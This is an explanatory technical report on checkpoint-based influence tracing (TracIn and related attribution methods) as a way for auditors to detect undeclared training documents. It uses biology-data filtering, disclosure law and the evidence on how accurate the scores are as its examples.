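# Checkpoint-based influence tracing as a test for undisclosed training documents

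## What is the auditor looking for, and what do they have to work with?

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. For a language model, those examples are documents such as web pages, papers, books and code. An attribution method gives each document an influence score, which estimates how much training on that document made a particular answer more likely. One family of methods, which includes the well-known TracIn, computes the score from copies of the model that the developer saved during training. Attribution is usually applied to a dataset whose contents nobody disputes, but an auditor would use the scores to check whether the developer has told the truth about the dataset.

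Suppose a developer releases a language model and says it filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, the general text the model learns from in the long first phase of training. An auditor asks the model specialist questions in that field, and it answers many of them correctly. The *declared corpus*, the documents the developer says it trained the model on, does not seem to explain these answers. The auditor suspects an *undeclared document*, one the developer used but left out of the declaration. The *query* is the prompt and answer whose origin the auditor wants to explain.

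### How surprising would the answers be?

That depends on how well filtering works. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides good public evidence. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from a general web corpus. The last 50 billion, used in a closing phase called annealing, mixed web text with scientific papers and instructional material. One model was trained on all the data and the others on what was left after filtering, with all other settings identical, so the filter is the only plausible cause of a large difference between them.

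The filter uses a list of specialist terms, which a language model extracted from papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. The strong version removes any document containing two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents, many of them harmless. The weak version filters the pretraining data the same way but uses a small classifier to check the flagged annealing documents, and removes only 4.96% of the annealing documents. Every variant added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

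O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a test of harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. They ran it in two formats. In one, the model picks from four options. In the other, they score each answer separately so that the model cannot compare the options. The table also includes an "extra weak" filter, whose scores come from the model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a model from EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work.

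| Model | Hazard test, four options shown | Hazard test, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Extra weak filter | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the harder format, the strongly filtered model does no better than guessing, and its general knowledge barely suffers. A model that answers such questions well after competent filtering would therefore be odd, though it is hard to say how odd. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance in that format, because the team stopped training once a model reached 50% on the public version of the test, and 6.9 billion weights is small by commercial standards. O'Brien and colleagues also note that the large developers who mention filtering don't say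 precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A developer's claim to have filtered its data could therefore refer to anything in the table, or to something weaker.

### Where else the knowledge could have come from

Undeclared documents are one explanation among several, and some of the others are much cheaper to check.

An auditor should first check whether the model has any knowledge to explain. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which made up nearly a third of the test. An auditor who relies on multiple-choice scores without this kind of cleaning may end up investigating a guessing strategy.

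The model may also have looked the answer up. Many products connect a model to a search tool, which can supply information at answer time that was never in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The team's EleutherAI blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the filtered model it describes was close to chance without the abstract. The auditor can rule out lookup by running the bare weights with no tools or network connection.

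Later fine-tuning is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short, on a narrower set of text. The developer in the example claimed only to have filtered the *pretraining* data, so the claim would be true but misleading if the fine-tuning set were full of specialist papers. The auditor can test for this by computing how probable the answer was under the last copy of the weights saved before fine-tuning began. If the weights are public, an outsider could also have done the fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models with two passes over 24,453 expert-selected papers, about 300 million tokens in all. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise them at all. At least for models like these, fine-tuning on ordinary text is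 a poor explanation for hazardous knowledge, and deliberate fine-tuning on that many specialist papers is only a partial one.

The source can also be a declared document that the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would overlook the same material in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the classifier's training set. A lenient threshold can also let documents through. The extra weak filter used the same two stages with a more lenient threshold, removed just 0.94% of pretraining documents, and left its model with a fair amount of the unfiltered model's knowledge. A developer could run a filter like that and describe it honestly, so the auditor has to check for missed documents by searching the declared corpus itself, not by reading a description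 of it. This is the easiest case for influence scores, because nobody disputes that the developer used the documents.

The model might also have inferred the answer from permitted text, since an ordinary virology textbook contains much of the knowledge that a specialist question assumes. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of the training documents, which would make inference a minor route. One of their failed experiments is weak evidence against this. They trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong, and performance on the hazard test often went up. The improvement apparently did not require a document containing the right answer. They guess that biology-flavoured text helped the models exploit regularities in the questions.

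The clean test of whether a model inferred an answer is to train a second model on the declared corpus alone and give it the same query. Each training run took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations for a 6.9-billion-weight model, and retraining a large commercial model is probably infeasible. Choosing queries carefully is a substitute that takes less computation. An arbitrary value from a laboratory measurement is hard to infer from general principles, whereas a conclusion that any competent biologist would reach is very weak evidence about the training data.

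If every other explanation fails, the remaining one is an undeclared document. But elimination is unreliable because several explanations can be true at once. For example, a leaky filter may supply half the knowledge and a fine-tuning set the rest. The auditor would therefore much prefer positive evidence that the model was trained on an undeclared document.

### Detecting, describing, naming

Positive evidence of what, though? "Finding the hidden data" covers three tasks, and a method can succeed at one and be useless for another.

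*Detection* means showing that the developer used training data it did not declare. The auditor may not need to know what that data was. If the auditor reruns part of the training on the declared data and gets clearly different weights, that is evidence against the declaration, whatever the missing text contained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) builds on this idea. Detection is enough for a regulator who only needs to know whether a declaration was false.

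*Description* means identifying the material's subject, language and type of source, such as journal papers or forum posts. A safety team deciding what else to test the model for would want this and might not care about the documents' titles. The auditor can already guess the subject from the model's answers, but not the type of source, because a review article and lecture notes can contain the same fact.

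*Naming* means identifying the document. It requires proof of *membership*, which means that the developer trained on this particular document rather than another with the same content. Rightsholders need such proof, and so does anyone tracing a leak of restricted material.

Influence scores attach to individual documents, and an auditor can only score documents they have. A *candidate document* is one that the auditor holds and scores, whether or not the developer ever used it. If the true source is not among the candidates, another document will still rank first, so the top rank alone does not identify the source.

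### What "declared" means in 2026

So far this report has treated the declared corpus as a definite set of documents that an auditor could open and search. The two main disclosure laws, in the European Union and California, do not require developers to provide one.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of that summary. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not text that a model retrieves when answering. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, meaning those with more than 3% of all the public data of that type. For text they scraped themselves, they list the top 10% of internet domains by volume (smaller companies list the top 5%, or 1,000 domains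 if that is fewer). For commercially licensed data, they need only state that licences exist and what type of content the licences cover. They report total text size as one of three bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

The Commission says that the template does not require details of the specific works used, and that its AI Office will supervise the duty without checking whether specific content went into a model. According to the notice, supervision and enforcement begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the fines would be for a bad summary, and a good summary can still omit the text that matters. If the public datasets total 10 trillion tokens, one of 300 billion tokens could go unnamed under the 3% rule for naming datasets. That is about a thousand times the amount of specialist text in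 the fine-tuning experiment above. The template has a section on removing *illegal* content, but biology papers are mostly legal, so a filter like the one in the example would not obviously belong there.

California's law, *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), is shorter. It required developers to post documentation by 1 January 2026 for generative systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must include a "high-level summary of the datasets" with twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (ranges are allowed), and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. The last item should reveal a biology filter, though a sentence would probably satisfy it. The law does not require a list of documents. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, notes that the statute neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism.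 Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court and asked for it to be suspended while the lawsuit proceeds. The court refused in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). By July the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting greater transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

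An auditor working from public summaries therefore cannot tell whether the developer declared most documents. The audit needs the corpus itself, and the developer has to hand it over, either voluntarily or under some stronger legal power than these. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor receives the training data in order, the code and the intermediate weights, and keeps them confidential.

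Researchers can practise on open models in the meantime. EleutherAI has released 18 models from the filtering experiment, most with intermediate copies of the weights, and its *Deep Ignorance* collection page includes the original, unfiltered datasets for both training phases. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the removed documents as a set, out of caution, but those documents are still in the unfiltered data, unlabelled, and the filtering code is public. A researcher could treat the unfiltered model as the one being audited, the filtered data as its declared corpus, and the removed documents as the undeclared ones. This would be easier than a real audit, because the removed documents make up 8% of the corpus, while a developer might hide only a few hundred papers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents an older set of models that were all trained on the same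 data in the same order, which an auditor would also want.

### Loss, gradients and checkpoints

The intermediate weights are what checkpoint-based tracing runs on, and to see why they are useful one needs a rough picture of training.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The *loss* on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. For a text *z* of *T* tokens and a model with weights *w*,

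L(z, w) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token *t* of *z*, given the tokens before it; *w*)

where the sum runs over all *T* tokens. A token with probability 1/2 contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 1/100 contributes 4.6. The more probable the text is under the model, the lower the loss.

Now imagine nudging a single weight up by a tiny amount and noting how much the loss on *z* changes. Doing this for every weight gives a list of 6.9 billion numbers for the models above. That list is the *gradient*, written ∇L(z, w). As a direction in the space of all possible weights, it points the way in which the loss on *z* rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way:

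new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over a batch of text)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the move. In practice, developers use optimisers that rescale the gradient first. Each update is a *training step*. The annealing phase of the Deep Ignorance models used 50 billion tokens over 11,921 steps, which works out to about 4.2 million tokens per step, so any one paper's gradient was averaged with those of thousands of other documents.

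A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that the developer saved during training, and a *segment* is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. EleutherAI provides 101 checkpoints for each pretraining-stage model. If they are evenly spaced, a segment covers about 5 billion tokens, or roughly four million documents. The auditor has the weights at both ends of a segment but no record of how they changed in between.

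The auditor can compute the loss on a query at every checkpoint and see in which segments of training, between one checkpoint and the next, it fell. A sharp fall in one segment suggests that something in that segment's data taught the model the answer, or at least helped. The segment still contains about four million declared documents, plus any the developer did not declare.

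## How does summing gradients over checkpoints score a document?

When the query's loss falls between two checkpoints, millions of documents may have contributed, so the auditor needs a way to divide the fall among them. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for this called TracIn. They start from an exact but impractical score, then approximate it so that it can be computed from an ordinary set of saved checkpoints.

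### The ideal score

Suppose for now that training uses one document per step. Let w_t be the weights just before step *t*, *d* a document and *q* the query. The ideal score adds up the fall in the query's loss at every step that used *d*:

ideal score(d, q) = Σ [L(q, w_t) − L(q, w_t+1)], over the steps *t* that used *d*

In a run of three steps, the query's loss might go from 4.0 to 3.4, then 3.5, then 3.1. The first and third steps used a virology paper, and the second used a football report. The virology paper's ideal score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The football report's is −0.1, because the loss rose at that step. Pruthi and colleagues call documents with positive scores *proponents* and documents with negative scores *opponents*.

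The two scores add up to 0.9, which is also the total fall from 4.0 to 3.1. Lemma 3.1 in the TracIn paper states that this always happens:

Σ ideal score(d, q), over all training documents = L(q, w_0) − L(q, w_T)

Here w_0 is the weights before training and w_T is the weights at the end. The result follows because each step used exactly one document, so the scores of all the documents add up to the total drop in loss over all the steps. When the drops are added, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last losses remain.

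The lemma covers every document the developer used, declared or not. If an auditor knew the ideal score of every declared document, they could subtract the sum from the total fall in the query's loss, and any remainder would come from undeclared documents. Nobody can do this for a real model. Computing the ideal score requires the query's loss before and after each step, so someone would have to choose the query before training began or save the weights after every step. Real training also uses many documents in each step, so the change in loss comes from the whole batch rather than any single document.

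### From a fall in loss to a product of gradients

The first approximation replaces the measured fall with one computed from gradients. A single training step moves the weights only slightly, and for a small move the query's gradient is enough to predict the new loss:

L(q, w_t+1) ≈ L(q, w_t) + ∇L(q, w_t) · (w_t+1 − w_t)

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Under plain gradient descent, a step on document *d* moves the weights by −η_t ∇L(d, w_t), where η_t is the learning rate at that step. Substituting this into the line above gives

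L(q, w_t) − L(q, w_t+1) ≈ η_t ∇L(d, w_t) · ∇L(q, w_t)

If the two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the document's loss also lowers the query's. If they are at right angles, the step leaves the query's loss unchanged, and if they point in opposite directions, it raises the query's loss. The error in this first-order estimate is of order η², so halving the learning rate η cuts it to about a quarter.

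This form also solves the problem of batches. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, consider the naive solution of splitting the measured fall equally among the documents in the batch, and point out that it gives helpful and harmful documents the same score. The gradient version separates them. The update uses the average of the batch's gradients, so the predicted fall is a sum with one term per document, and each document gets its own term:

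TracIn(d, q) = (1/b) Σ η_t ∇L(d, w_t) · ∇L(q, w_t), over the steps *t* whose batch contained *d*

where *b* is the number of documents in a batch.

Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with 240,000 weights. For 100 test images, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change. This supports the approximation, but the network was very small, and the experiment tested only the single-step prediction, which an auditor with a few saved checkpoints cannot use.

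### Dropping everything except the checkpoints

TracIn as defined so far needs the weights at every step that used the document, and a record of which steps those were. The auditor has neither for an undeclared document. The version that works from checkpoints is called TracInCP:

TracInCP(d, q) = Σ η_i ∇L(d, w_i) · ∇L(q, w_i), over the saved checkpoints *i*

Here w_i is the weights at checkpoint *i*, and η_i is the learning rate in the segment that ends there. Pruthi and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions:

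- Training visits each document exactly once between consecutive checkpoints. The weights at the next checkpoint then stand in for the unknown weights at the moment of the visit.
- The learning rate stays constant within a segment.
- The optimiser is plain gradient descent, without momentum (which carries over part of the previous updates) and without separate rescaling of each weight's gradient.

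The first assumption fits language models badly, because they usually train on most documents only once or a few times in pretraining, whereas image classifiers train on the same pictures dozens or hundreds of times. A document that the model saw once, in segment 40 of 100, still gets a term for each of the 100 checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues say that only an approximate version of Lemma 3.1 needs this assumption, and that the score is useful without it. The score may well be useful for ranking documents, but without the assumption the scores no longer add up to the fall in the query's loss, so the auditor cannot look for a remainder.

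Varying learning rates are a smaller worry, because the developer's records should include them and the auditor can use an average for each segment. Researchers disagree about whether the formula must change for other optimisers. Pruthi and colleagues expect it to keep the same form, but Hammoudeh and Lowd think the method would have to change significantly to match Adam, a popular optimiser that uses both momentum and rescaling.

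TracInCP also drops two parts of TracIn's formula. The first is the division by the batch size *b*. Because *b* is the same for every document, dropping it doesn't change the ranking, but a raw TracInCP score must be divided by *b* to give an estimated fall in loss. The second is the restriction to steps whose batch contained the document *d*. TracInCP sums over all the checkpoints, whatever the batches contained. Pruthi and colleagues accept that the score can therefore describe what a document *would* have done if training had visited it at each checkpoint, and that one can compute it for a document outside the training set.

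### A worked example

A simple example uses a model with two weights, three checkpoints and a constant learning rate of 0.1. The auditor has a query and two candidate documents, A and B, and computes the gradient of each at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Query's gradient | A's gradient | A's term | B's gradient | B's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | (1, −2) | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
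| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | (0, 1) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 |
| **Score** | | | **0.401** | | **0.102** |

At the first checkpoint, training on A would lower both weights, and both changes would help the query. Training on B would lower the first weight, which helps, and raise the second, which hurts by the same amount, so B scores zero there (2 × 1 + 1 × −2 = 0). At the second checkpoint the documents help equally, but through different weights. A's total score is about four times B's, and three quarters of A's score comes from the first checkpoint.

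The auditor adds a third candidate, C, which the developer never used. C covers the same material as A in much the same words, and its gradients happen to be identical to A's, so it also scores 0.401. The formula does not depend on whether the developer used the document, so the auditor cannot tell A from C by the score alone.

The optimiser can also change a document's effect. Suppose, in the same example, that it halves every move along the first weight and doubles every move along the second. B's true effect at the first checkpoint is then 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 0.5 + 1 × −2 × 2) = −0.3, so a document that TracInCP scores as neutral there would have been a strong opponent. Real optimisers apply a different scale to each of billions of weights, and the scales change during training. An auditor who has the optimiser's saved state as well as the weights could include this rescaling in the formula,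 but one who has only the weights would have to guess it.

### What the 2020 experiments tested

Pruthi and colleagues tested the method mainly on finding mislabelled images, not hidden documents. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 50,000 training examples. They trained a classifier on the correct labels, then gave 10% of the training images the wrong label that this classifier scored highest. After training again on the corrupted set, they scored each image's influence on itself, using the same image as both document and query. They reasoned that a mislabelled image is an outlier. Training on other images pushes the model away from the wrong label, so they expected most of the fall in the image's loss to come from training on the image itself.

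Ranking the images by this score put over 80% of the mislabelled ones in the first 20% of the list. Someone checking those first 10,000 images would have found more than 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, compared with about 1,000 in a random order. Two other methods, influence functions and representer points, put less than half of the mislabelled images in the first 20%. Representer points score examples by their similarity in the network's last layer. The team also used only the last layer's weights for TracInCP and influence functions, partly because influence functions required too much computation on the whole network.

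This was a good result in 2020, but it is only indirect evidence for an auditor, who needs to measure the influence of one text on another. Self-influence picks out unusual examples. The experiment also broke the assumption that each example is visited once per segment, because the team used every thirtieth checkpoint from a run of 270 passes over the data. This did little harm because every image was visited 30 times in each segment. In pretraining, visits are spread unevenly across segments, and an undeclared document could appear in any one of them.

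They also tried TracInCP on text, as an illustration rather than an evaluation. They trained a classifier on 560,000 short Wikipedia entries to predict what type of thing each entry described. The query was an entry on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain in the 1930s, whom the model correctly classed as an office holder. The three proponents they print are entries on other officials, such as a Swiss federal chancellor. The opponents are entries labeled "artist" about people with some link to politics, including a boy-band singer who was also a politician. These results are sensible, but none of the proponents is about Azaña; they are entries that helped the model learn the category it had to predict for the query.

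Before reading that list, Pruthi and colleagues removed the training examples that the model misclassified. Such examples have large gradients and appear as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat this as a general weakness of gradient products, which can be large because two gradients point the same way or merely because one of them is long. If B's gradients in the example were ten times as long, B would score 1.02, well above A, even though its gradients would be no better aligned. Documents that the model already predicts well have the opposite problem, because their short gradients give them low scores.

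As a remedy, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length before multiplying. In the example, A then scores 0.210 and B scores 0.160, a much narrower gap. The division also removes the length of the query's gradient, so the last checkpoint gets as much weight as the first, which is an improvement only if the two should count equally.

### Which checkpoints carry the information

The final checkpoint alone is usually not enough to score a document. When the loss on a text stops falling, its gradient shrinks towards zero, and so does any product that contains it. In the example, the third checkpoint contributes only 0.25% of A's score. The small scores that remain can also be misleading. An auditor who had only the final weights would give A 0.001 and B 0.002, and rank the documents in the wrong order.

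Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. TracInCP scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the fuller TracIn scores, which use every step, than scores from the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when the loss was falling fast at the chosen checkpoints. The researchers advise sampling more often during such periods and avoiding the very beginning of training, where the loss fluctuates. Different checkpoints also hold different information. On CIFAR-10, the scores at the 30th checkpoint picked out relatively many mislabelled deer and frogs, while those at the 150th picked out more mislabelled trucks, probably because the classifier learned the classes at different times.

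The relevant loss for an auditor is the loss on the query. Tracking it across checkpoints takes little compute, so the auditor can do that first and then calculate gradients only for the segments where it fell. Those segments may come late in training. The Deep Ignorance models were trained on most of their scientific papers in the annealing phase, the last tenth of training, and the loss on a query about a specialist fact might well fall there after the loss on ordinary text had nearly levelled off. However, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which shrinks the late terms in TracInCP even if the gradients are large.

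### Methods that estimate the effect of removal

TracIn explains how the query's loss fell during training. The *removal effect* is the actual change in the query's loss when someone retrains the model without a document. The two can differ when, for example, the training data contains two near-identical copies of a paper. Removing one copy may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from the two together. Pruthi and colleagues use this case to argue that removal is the worse question to ask. An auditor looking for the sources of a fact might agree, but a claim that the model would not have known something without a document is a claim about removal.

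*Influence functions*, an older tool from statistics, estimate the removal effect from the final weights alone. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, give the score as

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q, w\*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(d, w\*)

where w\* is the weights at which the training loss is lowest. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the predicted rise in the query's loss after removal. H is the Hessian, a table showing how the slope of the training loss along each weight changes as each weight moves. Multiplying by its inverse allows for the other documents, which hold the weights firmly in place where the loss curves sharply and loosely where it is flat. In the example, suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along the second weight as along the first. Using only the final gradients, A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.005,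 so the Hessian restores the order that the plain product got wrong. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, though, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and practitioners have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has converged to a unique minimum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that this rarely holds for neural networks and that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Newer versions replace H with a related matrix that always has an inverse, and ask how the weights would shift if they had to stay close to where training left them. Even then, influence functions cannot treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate stages, which an auditor may need to do.

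A second approach, *unrolled differentiation*, follows a document's effect through the rest of the run. Training on the document shifts the weights slightly, and every later step changes that shift. Along a direction with curvature *h*, each later step multiplies it by (1 − ηh). With η = 0.1 and *h* = 2, only 11% of the shift survives ten steps, whereas with *h* = 0.01 about 99% survives. TracIn does not account for this fading. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that if all the curvatures are set to zero, a method of this type reduces to nearly the same formula as TracIn, except that it always uses the query's gradient from the end of training. The exact calculation requires storing the weights from every step, so Bae and colleagues developed a less demanding approximation called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Their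 experiments used six checkpoints and three segments, on models of up to 120 million weights. SOURCE takes about as much computation as running influence functions once per checkpoint. It is useful to an auditor who has checkpoints but an incomplete log, because it does not assume convergence, can handle training in several stages, and does not require the exact step at which the model was trained on the document.

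*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does the calculation exactly. It starts from the query's gradient at the final weights and works backwards through every training step, reloading the weights and the batch each time and adding up each document's contribution. The result describes the particular model that the run produced, which is what an auditor wants to know about, rather than the average model that the same data might produce. In tests on a small image classifier and the fine-tuning of two language models, the predictions were very accurate. But each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Training also has to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in a document's weight must not change the result erratically, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to start the analysis a few hundred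 steps into training, which leaves the earliest documents unscored. The greatest obstacle in an audit is that MAGIC needs every batch in its original order. A developer who hid documents would have to supply a false log, and replaying it would normally produce different weights from those the developer reported. TracInCP is much cruder, but an auditor can run it with a handful of checkpoints, the learning rates and the text of a candidate document.

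## Do the scores predict what happens when a document is removed?

An auditor who says the model answers the query well because of a top-ranked document is making a claim about the removal effect. Researchers test such claims by retraining the model without some documents and comparing the actual change in loss with the change the scores predict. They have rarely tested TracInCP itself this way on language models, so much of the evidence comes from more refined methods of the same kind.

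### Leaving documents out and retraining

The *trajectory-specific leave-one-out* test removes one document *d* from one training step. The researcher reruns training from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, but omits *d* from the update at that step. The effect on the query *q* is

leave-one-out effect(d, q) = L(q, w′_T) − L(q, w_T)

where w_T is the original final weights and w′_T is the final weights of the rerun. A positive effect means that the document helped. Everything else has to stay the same, because a new random start would also change the loss, and the effect of one document could easily disappear in that noise.

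The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) comes from removing sets of documents. The researcher removes a random set (1% of the training data, say), retrains, and records the change in the query's loss. The predicted change for a set is the sum of its documents' scores. After many such removals, the researcher ranks the sets once by predicted change and once by observed change, and computes the rank correlation:

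LDS = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of sets and δ is the difference between a set's two ranks. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and guessing would score 0 on average. Only the order counts, so predictions that are all ten times too large can still score 1. A high LDS therefore supports claims that one set of documents mattered more than another, but not claims about how much either mattered.

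Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, ran a test of TracInCP small enough to work through by hand. They fine-tuned T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion weights, on four sets of 256 examples for 512 steps, saving a checkpoint every 128 steps. They then retrained for the same number of steps, leaving out one set each time. In one experiment, the queries asked which number comes after another and required an answer in digits.

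| Training set | Real effect of the set | Rank | TracInCP score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number, answer in digits | 1.263 | 1 | 0.090 | 2 |
| Next number, answer in words | 0.692 | 2 | 1.575 | 1 |
| Length of a word, answer in digits | −1.064 | 4 | −1.083 | 4 |
| Length of a word, answer in words | −0.891 | 3 | −0.582 | 3 |

Isonuma and Titov rescaled the numbers so that each column averages zero, so a negative number is below average but not necessarily harmful. TracInCP swaps the top two sets and ranks the others correctly. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

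A score of 0.8 is weak evidence here, because a random ordering of four sets would score at least that high one time in six. The mistake is at the top of the list, where an auditor would look first. TracInCP gave a nearly average score to the set that mattered most, even though that set had the same task and answer format as the queries. In a second experiment with different tasks, it swapped the same two positions and again scored 0.8. Gradients from the final checkpoint alone scored only 0.4 there, so the extra checkpoints helped.

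### Newer evidence on TracInCP and its relatives

There seems to be no published LDS from 2025 or 2026 for TracInCP with several checkpoints on a language model. The closest evidence is a test of whether the method finds the documents that taught a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so that only the documents about a fact could have taught it. When *N* documents taught a fact, fewer than 35% of TracIn's top *N* were among them. This test didn't measure the effect of removing documents, but TracIn is unlikely to predict that effect well when most of its top documents couldn't have taught the fact.

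Yu and colleagues also report retraining results on another benchmark, for three other gradient methods. Part of the error came from the loss. For a token that the model predicts with probability *p*, the gradient of the standard loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative, −log(p/(1 − p)). A token with probability 0.99 therefore gets only 1% of the weight it would get under the alternative, even if it is the token that expresses the fact. Switching to the alternative improved the retraining results of all three methods, by up to 4.9 times. TracInCP normally uses the standard loss, so it probably has the same weakness, and an auditor could make the same change.

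Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured the LDS of four other methods in one setting. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC, which follows every training step exactly, scored 0.983. SOURCE, which works from a few checkpoints, scored 0.387. Two influence-function methods that use a single checkpoint, EK-FAC and TrackStar, scored 0.257 and 0.184. Unlike TracInCP, SOURCE accounts for how a document's effect fades, so it would be surprising if TracInCP scored much higher than SOURCE in this setting. Barez and colleagues also suspect that using only some checkpoints makes TracInCP less accurate.

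### Scoring for the wrong optimiser

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tried to find out where the errors come from. They sort them into three kinds:

- *Config-level* errors arise when the formula does not match how the developer trained the model. It might assume a different optimiser, a different order of data or a different schedule of learning rates.
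- *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations inside the formula, mainly the assumption that small changes have proportional effects.
- *System-level* errors come from rounding and from GPUs that do not give exactly the same result twice. Even real retraining has these, and Deng and colleagues found them to be small.

The most damaging config-level error is the optimiser. TracIn's relatives share its assumption of plain gradient descent, but developers train almost all modern language models with AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

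m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

AdamW then moves the weight by −η × m/√v. (This leaves out some small corrections and AdamW's steady shrinking of the weights.) With β₁ = 0.9, only a tenth of a document's gradient enters *m* at the step that used the document. The rest of its push comes over the following steps, with about a third remaining after ten of them. Dividing by √v changes the direction of the push as well as its length, which is how candidate B in the earlier worked example changed from neutral to an opponent. The document also changes *v*, so removing the document alters the scale that AdamW applies to other documents' gradients.

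Deng and colleagues derived a score, *AdamW-influence*, that follows a document's effect through the weights and both averages. They compared it with *SGD-influence*, which follows the effect through every step but assumes plain gradient descent. The language-model tests used GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text, and Llama 3.2-1B (about a billion weights), fine-tuned on 512 instruction-answer pairs. The numbers are rank correlations between the scores and real leave-one-out effects.

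| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the influence score to the optimiser used in training raises the correlation to nearly double or more in every row. A control experiment shows that the gain comes from the match. When Deng and colleagues trained a small image classifier with plain gradient descent, SGD-influence scored 0.707 at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and AdamW-influence only 0.047. These tests are small, though. Each language-model correlation rests on 50 left-out examples, and the team tracked only a small random selection of the weights to save memory.

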